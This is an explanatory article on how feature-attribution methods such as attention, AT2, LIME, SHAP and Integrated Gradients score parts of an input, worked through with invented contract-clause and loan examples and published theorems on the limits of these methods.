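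Another idea is to train attention to focus on the words that people consider important. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) did this for models that judge how one person or thing in a sentence feels about another, or what one does to the other. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", annotators would mark "hurt". Training the attention to match such marks improved F1 or accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points, depending on the task.

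On one dataset the trained attention also became more faithful. With words ranked by attention weight, a reader had to go through about eight words of the untrained ranking to reach the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, but only two or three of the trained ranking. On the other dataset the trained attention only looked better. People preferred it in 34.7% of comparisons, preferred the untrained attention in 18.0%, and called the rest draws. But a reader had to go through about 17 words to reach the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotators' passages in this dataset were too long and included words the model didn't need. A company that trained its contract classifier on lawyers' highlights could likewise get maps that lawyers like but that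 misrepresent what the model used.

### Words that count against the decision

A high weight can also fall on a word that opposed the output, as "save" did in the clause. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The test removed the highest-scoring item in each explanation and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. Attention weights are never negative, so they always imply support for the decision.

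For raw attention, the direction was wrong in 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news stories and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these error rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Part of this improvement came from choosing a different top item. Multiplying by the size of the gradient alone, which cannot give a negative score, still cut the error rate on Yelp to 15%.

The test depends on removing items, so it has some of the weaknesses of leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing an item to reduce the risk that one was misleading. They also compared their test with four standard measures of faithfulness and found that those measures barely detected the errors in direction. An organisation could therefore choose an explanation method that does well on the usual tests but still highlights a carve-out as a reason for the flag.

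### Attention in current language models

A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that this worked poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. In one example, the model read a report of an American football game and correctly answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. The averaged attention was highest on an apparently arbitrary token, while one head attended to the three field-goal distances.

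Their method, AT2, learns which heads to rely on. They collected 2,000 prompts with the model's responses. For each prompt they blocked a random half of the tokens, so that no head in any layer could attend to them, and recorded how probable the same response remained. They did this 32 times per prompt, then fitted one coefficient for each head so that the attention weights predicted the measured changes as well as possible. For a new text, the score of a passage is:

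score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

Here each a is one head's attention to the passage, averaged over the tokens the model generates in its response, and each θ is that head's coefficient.

To see what the coefficients can do, suppose a two-head transformer has the same table of scores for the clause as the invented classifier, and fitting on many contracts has given its heads coefficients of 0.8 and −0.3.

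| | A: "accepts no liability" | B: "for any loss whatsoever" | C: "save as required by law" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average of the heads | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 × head 1 − 0.3 × head 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Measured average effect | 0.425 | 0.225 | −0.125 |

The last row averages the effect of each phrase over all combinations of the other two. For example, adding C changes the score by 0, −0.2, 0 or −0.3, an average of −0.125. The averaged map highlights C as strongly as A, but the fitted version gives C a negative score because head 2 usually attends to text that lowers the score.

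On real models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as measuring those effects directly for each new text, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the model. Fitting AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, but after that it needs less than half the time of one run for each new text. Coefficients fitted on general instructions worked nearly as well as those fitted on the task itself.

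Unlike a raw attention weight, which makes no definite prediction about the output, an AT2 score predicts how much the response depends on a passage. Anyone with access to the model can test this by removing the passage. The explanation comes from the effects of removal, and the attention weights are used only to estimate those effects with less computation. Blocking half the text at a time also handles repetition better than leave-one-out does, because two copies of a phrase will sometimes be blocked together.

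AT2 gives each head the same coefficient for every text. In a clause with no exclusion of liability, C has no effect on the model's score, but it would still get a negative AT2 score if head 2 kept attending to it. AT2 scores are also additive, so they can't show that A and B reinforce each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with the same kind of removal they had used to fit it. Their results therefore show that its predictions carry over to new texts, but not that removal is the right definition of influence, and they limit their claim of faithfulness accordingly.

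Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish text that influenced a statement from text that supports it. A model might call a liability clause unusual because of a sentence elsewhere in the contract that has no bearing on liability. AT2 could correctly give that sentence a high score, but a reviewer who assumed the sentence supported the model's claim would be mistaken.

The same approach works on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to estimate which parts of the written reasoning affected the final answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends it to models that reason about images. For each stretch of reasoning and each region of the image, the method records each head's average attention (1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads) and uses these averages to predict what would happen if the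 model could not attend to that region. The estimator is trained only on cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable when the answer is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

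## How do LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score the parts of an input?

AT2 uses attention weights to estimate what would happen if part of a text were missing. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP measure this directly by running the model on altered inputs, so they also work on a closed model if it returns a score. Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients. Each of these methods can turn the classifier's table of scores for the clause into one number per phrase, but the numbers differ between methods.

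### Leave-one-out and LIME

As a formula, leave-one-out is:

score of phrase i = f(all phrases) − f(all phrases except i)

For the clause, it gives the same 0.40, 0.30 and −0.30 as before. It takes only four runs of the model, but it uses only half of the table and so leaves out, for example, A's score of 0.50 on its own.

LIME uses more of the table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated model may behave roughly like a simple additive one for inputs close to the original. LIME makes altered copies of the text by deleting random words or phrases, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. It then looks for a base value and one coefficient per phrase that come as close as possible to the model's scores. For the clause, it minimises

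Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where g(z) = w₀ + w_A z_A + w_B z_B + w_C z_C

Here z_A is 1 if the copy contains phrase A and 0 if it doesn't, and f(z) is the model's score for the copy. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients w_A, w_B and w_C are the attribution. For longer texts, LIME first picks a few words to keep the result readable.

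A simplified LIME could use all eight combinations in the table with equal weights. The fit gives a base value of 0.10 and coefficients of 0.425 for A, 0.225 for B and −0.125 for C, the same average effects that AT2 estimated. It accounts for 88% of the variation in the eight scores. But it predicts 0.75 for A and B together, whereas the model gives 0.90, and it predicts an impossible −0.025 for C alone.

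LIME's scores depend heavily on the weights. If each missing phrase halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 0.422, 0.256 and −0.178. If the weight falls so steeply that only copies missing one phrase count, LIME gives the leave-one-out scores. So C's score can be anywhere from −0.125 to −0.30 depending on σ, and the model doesn't determine which σ is right.

With long texts, LIME can only try a random sample of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the explanation adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even near the original input. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

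### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them to define SHAP. Suppose we start with an empty clause, add the phrases one at a time, and credit each phrase with the change it makes in the model's output. The credit depends on the order, so a phrase's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

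| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.217 | −0.133 |

Each row adds up to 0.50, the full clause's score minus the empty clause's, so the averages do too. For n features, the formula is

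φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. Here v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the phrases involved. A and B together add 0.30 more than they do separately, so each gets 0.15. C lowers the score only by softening A, so part of that reduction counts against A and takes 0.133 off A's score.

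The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces them exactly if it uses all the combinations and particular weights, and they called this version Kernel SHAP. The weights for the empty and full inputs are infinite, which forces the fit to match the model on both. With three phrases, the other six combinations have equal weights, so Kernel SHAP differs from the simplified LIME only in that the fit must give exactly 0.10 for the empty clause and 0.60 for the full one.

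Lundberg and Lee also proved that, for a given table of scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the values and the base value add up to the model's output. Second, features missing from the input get a value of zero. Third, a feature's value never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee argued that LIME may lack the first or third property because it sets its weights by rule of thumb.

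But the proof takes the table as given. We can delete a phrase from a contract, but a loan applicant always has some age and some income, so somebody has to decide what the score "without income" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of deciding this and found that they gave very different results. In their view, the uniqueness result is therefore no reason to trust any one of them.

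### Integrated Gradients

Plain gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a reference input and moving to the actual input in a straight line, changing all the features together. It measures each feature's gradient along the way, averages it, and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

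IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input.

A clause can't contain half a phrase, but the vectors that represent it inside a model can take in-between values. Let a, b and c run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present), and suppose the score is

0.10 + 0.40a + 0.10b + 0.30ab − 0.20ac − 0.10abc

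This formula gives all eight scores in the table. On the straight line, a, b and c all equal α, so the gradient for A is 0.40 + 0.10α − 0.10α², which averages 0.417. The results for B and C are 0.217 and −0.133, which match the Shapley values. The two methods won't always agree, because a real network's in-between scores can follow a different curve. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

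Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring this sum within 5% of the exact total, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in output. This check can miss errors in individual scores. With only four steps, the clause gets 0.416, 0.241 and −0.172. The total, 0.484, is within 5% of 0.50, but C's score is off by more than a quarter.

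### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated faults in the attribution from faults in the model or the altered inputs, so they justified Integrated Gradients by proving that it has certain properties. One is completeness, which means the scores add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for the reference input.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
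|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0.425 | 0.225 | −0.125 | 0.525 |
| Shapley values | 0.417 | 0.217 | −0.133 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.417 | 0.217 | −0.133 | 0.50 |

The difference is 0.50, so only the last two are complete. Completeness is useful when the amount matters, as in an insurance premium, because nothing is left unexplained or counted twice. But it does little to determine how the total is divided. Giving A the full 0.50 and the others nothing would also be complete.

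Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Suppose the company averages its classifier with a cruder one that adds 0.60 whenever A is present and ignores everything else. The Shapley value of A for the combined model is then the average of 0.417 and 0.60, or 0.508. All four methods in the table have this property. Linearity applies to the models' scores but not to their flags, because flags are set by a threshold, which is not a weighted sum.

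Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of such properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved four new versions, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a limited class that fits a list of properties. These results don't establish whether people can use the scores to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, which other theorems address.

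### A different reference input

The calculations so far compared the clause with an empty one. Suppose the supplier's standard template already contains phrase A, and a lawyer wants to know what the changes to the template did. The reference input is now A alone, with a score of 0.50. A is in both the reference and the clause, so it gets 0. Adding B raises the score by 0.40 before C is added and by 0.30 afterwards, an average of 0.35. Adding C lowers the score by 0.20 before B is added and by 0.30 afterwards, an average of 0.25.

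| Reference input | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty clause | 0.417 | 0.217 | −0.133 | 0.50 |
| Template containing A | 0 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

Both rows are correct. The first divides up the difference in score between this clause and no clause, and the second divides up the difference between this clause and the template. A highlight based on the second row would leave "accepts no liability" uncoloured, although deleting it would remove the flag. The system would also flag the template, so the second row explains a 0.10 rise in the score, not why the clause was flagged. A company that showed the highlights without naming the reference input could mislead its lawyers even though the numbers are accurate.

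Even the way the data is coded can change a feature's score. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with all zeros as the reference input. If the data codes men as 0, gender contributes 0 to the prediction for a man. If it codes men as 1, gender contributes −10, although the model and the man are the same. Using the average person as the reference removes this discrepancy, but that average is part male and part female, which matches nobody in the data.

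Text has no obvious neutral reference either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every word's vector with zeros. They concede that the result is not a valid text, but they found it worked well and suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

### Five choices

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and traces many differences between methods to five choices, though not every method involves all five.

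| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Deleting a phrase, or replacing an income with other applicants' incomes |
| Reference | What the method compares the input with | An empty clause or a template |
| Path | How the method gets from the reference to the input | The straight line in Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | LIME's random deletions and their weights |
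| Conservation rule | What total the method passes back through a network's layers | Each layer passes on the full score, divided among its inputs |

The conservation rule applies to methods that work backwards from the output, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. For Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most important choice. Two versions are common for data about people. The marginal version replaces an absent feature with values from randomly chosen people. The conditional version takes values only from people who match the applicant on the features still present. The two versions give the same scores if the features are independent, but features in credit data rarely are.

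In a hypothetical example, a lender's model uses only income to score risk. It gives a risk of 0.6 to applicants with low incomes and 0.2 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and half live in the east of the city, where 80% have low incomes. An applicant from the east with a low income gets 0.6, and the average is 0.4, so the difference to explain is 0.2.

The marginal version gives all 0.20 to income and nothing to the district. In the conditional version, knowing only the district raises the expected risk to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The district therefore gets 0.12 if we add it before income and 0 if we add it after, which averages to 0.06. Income gets the remaining 0.14.

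If the applicant asks what the model used, 0.06 for the district is wrong, because the model doesn't use the district. But a validator might want to know that high scores are more common in the east, which the marginal version doesn't show. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction and recommends marginal scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for studying relationships in the data.

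They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, with a linear model that predicts the log odds of default. They ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other, set them to the average value one at a time, and recorded how the predicted log odds changed. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to the average. Some of these changes, such as setting age to the average, are also impossible for real applicants.

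The marginal version can pair one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of work. The model never learned from such applicants, so its scores for them may be meaningless. The conditional version avoids these combinations but is hard to calculate. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt, every feature gets the same score, because the applicant is the only match. Treating similar values as matches helps, but they found no clear way to decide how similar the values must be.

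Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then suggested assuming that features are independent to make it easier to compute, which produces the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is conceptually right and that SHAP should not have been defined with the conditional one. But *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the rules of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The "SHAP values" listed in a refusal letter could therefore be either version.

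### When explanations conflict

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 said they had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees rarely compared the scores directly, since different methods use different scales, and instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

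Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that hold the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match on both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs in the same order.

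The two attributions in the reference-input table show how strict these measures can be. The top two phrases, ranked by size, are A and B when the reference is the empty clause, and B and C when it is the template. Feature agreement and sign agreement are both 0.5, and rank agreement is 0 because B moves from second place to first. Yet both attributions come from the same method and model, and neither contains an error.

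Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news stories and images. For a neural network that used seven features of each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Kernel SHAP used all 128 combinations of features, and the researchers ran the other methods until their scores settled, so random sampling does not explain the disagreement. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants, who had 20 features each, and worse still for the news stories. Most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in a story.

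For images, agreement between the methods depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because a plain gradient measures the effect of a small change, while Integrated Gradients measures a contribution relative to a reference. On the defendants' data, the two consistently disagreed, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict tells us about the model only if both methods were set up with the same choices, and they propose a checklist for reporting those choices. That seems right, but it doesn't help a loan officer who gets two lists of features with no mention of the choices behind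 them.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for predictions that defendants would reoffend. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0%. They cited the method's theory or how recently it came out in 33% of cases, a match with their intuition in 32%, and the suitability of LIME or SHAP for data in tables in 23%. People who choose by intuition favor explanations that seem plausible, and none of these reasons involves checking what the model did in each case.

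Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts at work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 people. The result is still worrying because these participants explain models professionally.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful.

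### Where the methods work well

When a model is additive, most of these methods give each feature its exact contribution. Tajouri and colleagues describe an imaginary lender that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature: 0.2 for low income, 0.3 for two defaults and −0.1 for a stable job. Leave-one-out, an unrestricted linear fit, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all return these amounts when the applicant is compared with one who has none of these features. The order in which features are added doesn't matter because there are no interactions to divide. Conditional SHAP is the exception, since it would still spread credit among correlated features. Many traditional credit models are additive before a final conversion to a probability, so a lender can read the contributions directly from the model.

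The methods are also good at exposing gross errors during development. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. A contract classifier could similarly learn to recognise one difficult supplier's letterhead, and its accuracy on that supplier's contracts would hide the problem.

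Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a design fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's failure to fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The exact scores mattered little in either case, because the attributions only had to point to something that looked wrong, which the developers could then confirm by inspecting the data or the network.

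## Can an attribution predict what the model would do with a different input?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions don't guarantee correct predictions about what the model would do with a different input. A refused applicant who learns that income added 0.50 to their approval score may wrongly conclude that a higher income would add more, and a validator who sees an attribution near zero may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature.

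### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.65. The reference income is €20,000. An applicant who earns €40,000 scores 0.60, so the lender refuses. Three different models fit these facts:

| Income | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
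| €38,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| €40,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €42,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to income | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Income is the only feature, so it gets the whole difference, 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, however the score changes near €40,000. Under the rising model, another €2,000 of income would secure the loan. Under the falling model, it would lower the score, and the applicant would have got the loan by earning €2,000 less, as might happen with a subsidised loan for people on modest incomes. Under the flat model, earning €2,000 more would leave the score unchanged.

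The sign of the attribution doesn't predict the effect of more income either. A fourth model's output could be 0.90 at the reference income, fall to 0.50 at €36,000, and from there rise exactly as the rising model's does. The attribution would be −0.30, although more income would help the applicant just as much.

A plain gradient is not complete, but it does better here. It is 0.025 per €1,000 of income for the rising model, −0.025 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one. But it only describes the effect of very small changes, and the score can change direction just beyond them.

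### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. They treat drawing a conclusion from an attribution as a statistical test. For the loan, the null hypothesis could be that the score falls as income increases within €2,000 of the applicant's income, and the alternative that the score rises. The test uses only the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. A fixed rule such as "reject if the attribution is positive" also counts as a test, with a rejection probability of 0 or 1.

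Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Both are guarantees for a whole class of models, so the model on which the test does worst sets the figure. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin that lands on "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any other coin too. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for every test that uses only complete and linear attributions,

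specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no such test can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The main assumption is that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Many ordinary neural networks compute such functions. The result also requires the reference to be far enough from €40,000. If the reference were €39,000, the attribution would be the change in score over the last €1,000, which does help predict what happens near €40,000.

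The proof uses additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the model adds up their heights. Linearity means that the attribution to income depends only on the income curve. Completeness then means that the attribution equals the curve's height at the applicant's income minus its average height over the reference inputs. We can draw the curve however we like within €2,000 of the applicant's income, then change it outside that range until the average produces whatever attribution we want. The same method works for every other feature.

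For any test that uses only the attribution, there is therefore a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions. If the test rejects the null hypothesis with probability p for one model, it must do so with the same probability for the other. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The same argument applies when a validator wants to know whether a feature has any effect near an input, because a flat curve and a steep one can also have identical attributions.

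### Networks trained on real data

To find out whether such awkward curves occur outside proofs, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on real datasets, including measurements of wine quality and a standard collection of small photographs. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features. They then compared the attributions with the networks' actual behavior near each input, checking whether the output rose or fell with the feature, or whether it changed at all.

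In the tests, sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, as they would with guessing. Some tests had an accuracy above 50%, but guessing can achieve that too. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rising" will be right 80% of the time. These results are better evidence about practice than the theorem is, because nobody designed the networks to fool the methods, but they cover only the tasks and ranges that the researchers chose.

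### Asking the model instead

Running the model with an income of €42,000 answers the applicant's question. Checking whether income matters anywhere between €38,000 and €42,000 takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a test that runs the model on random inputs from a range and counts the feature as mattering if the output changes. The test never gives a false positive when the output is constant across the range. Each additional run lowers the chance of missing a real change, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change with the input. Without that limit, the score could jump and return between two tested incomes.

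For example, suppose the score can't change by more than 0.05 per €1,000, and we want to detect any difference from 0.60 of at least 0.05. A score that far from 0.60 can't return to it in less than €1,000, so it must differ from 0.60 over at least a quarter of the €4,000 range. Each random query therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding the difference, and 11 queries will find it more than 95% of the time.

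The number of queries needed rises quickly if several features can change together. Suppose the same limit on steepness applies to them jointly, with a quarter of each feature's range in place of €1,000. With two features, the difference might then show up in only a sixteenth of the combinations, and we would need 47 queries for the same confidence. With ten, it might show up in only one combination in a million, and we would need about three million queries. Testing ten features one at a time would take only 110 queries, but would miss effects that appear only when several change at once. Exact Shapley values for ten features require 1,024 combinations for each reference applicant, or 102,400 runs for 100 reference applicants. That may be practical for a credit model on the lender's own computers, but expensive for a large language model whose provider charges for every request.

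### Advice that is useful but can jump

Complete and linear methods were not designed to give advice, but methods designed for it face a different limit, which applies to every attribution method. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the input, and shows that no method can guarantee two properties at once. The first is that if the person can get the result they want with a change within their means, the attribution points towards such a change. The second is robustness, which means that a tiny difference between two inputs does not produce a large difference in their attributions. Without robustness, two nearly identical applicants could get very different advice.

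Their example is a website that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background have too little contrast. Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. The contrast score is x², and the website accepts the picture if the score is at least 1. Suppose the user can change x by up to 1.5.

At x = 0.7, the user has to lighten the background, because a darker one would have to reach −1, which is 1.7 away. At x = −0.7, the user has to darken it. The attribution must therefore be positive at 0.7 and negative at −0.7, and if it changes smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point the user can't tell from the attribution which way to change the background, even though at least one of the two changes is within reach everywhere in between and would fix the picture. A method that always gives useful advice has to jump from "darken" to "lighten".

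Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions such as enough room for the input to vary, any goal that depends only on the model's outputs has a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. They also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on real profile pictures. For one rejected picture, each method gave every pixel the same value, which was large and positive for a version of LIME, tiny and negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. None of these maps would have helped the user, because brightening every pixel equally does not improve the contrast.

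When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize useful advice. This seems right, because two people with almost the same picture can receive opposite advice and both succeed. They also suggest giving people all the changes that would work, rather than just one. The supplier whose clause was flagged in the invented example would learn that deleting either phrase A or phrase B is enough. A single piece of advice can have both properties if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, because the nearest accepted input then moves smoothly as the person's own input changes. Linear classifiers have regions like this, but the website doesn't, because it accepts both very light and very dark backgrounds.

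### The coin-flip reading

In *A PNAS Paper Proved SHAP Cannot Beat a Coin Flip*, Kessler writes that the theorem about complete and linear methods guarantees that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for neural networks carry no more signal than random ones. The article later concedes that the theorem concerns the worst case. The theorem does not show that the attributions are random. In the loan example, 0.50 is exactly how much the applicant's score differs from the reference score. The theorem also does not show that attributions fail on every network. For a particular model, a positive attribution to income might nearly always go with a rising score, but somebody would have to check this on the model itself, because completeness and linearity don't guarantee it.

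Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) also misstate the result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

### When an attribution does narrow things down

How well we can predict from an attribution depends on what else we know about the model. If the lender's model is linear in income, a contribution of 0.50 over €20,000 means 0.025 for every €1,000, and the applicant can work out that €2,000 more would be enough. If we know only that the score never falls as income rises, the extra €2,000 won't lower the score but might leave it unchanged.

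Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with all the models in a class that give the applicant the same score, then keep only those whose score has the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the original set. "The score was 0.60 because the model gave 0.60" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out none of the models that give that score.

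By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. A decision tree splits the inputs into boxes and gives each box one output. SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs in tiny boxes and give almost any output elsewhere. Credit models often add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the result for single shallow trees doesn't establish whether SHAP is informative for these sums. "Informative" is also a weak standard, because even a tiny reduction in flexibility meets it.

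SHAP gives each feature in an additive model its exact contribution, but those attributions may not predict what the model would do with a different input. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses additive models, and Günther and colleagues found SHAP uninformative for additive models built from deep trees. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP succeeds exactly when there are no interactions between features, but this does not conflict with those findings because it considers SHAP values across all inputs, not just for one applicant. In the loan example, the attributions at €38,000, €40,000 and €42,000 are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 for the rising model, and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for the falling one. Together they show whether the model's output rises or falls with income, but computing them requires running the model at the other incomes, and those outputs would show the same thing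 without SHAP.

Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check: train an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. They found a large gap in accuracy on a task of recognising birds in photographs. The check can reveal hidden interactions, but passing it does not mean that one applicant's attribution can predict how a pay rise would affect the model's decision.

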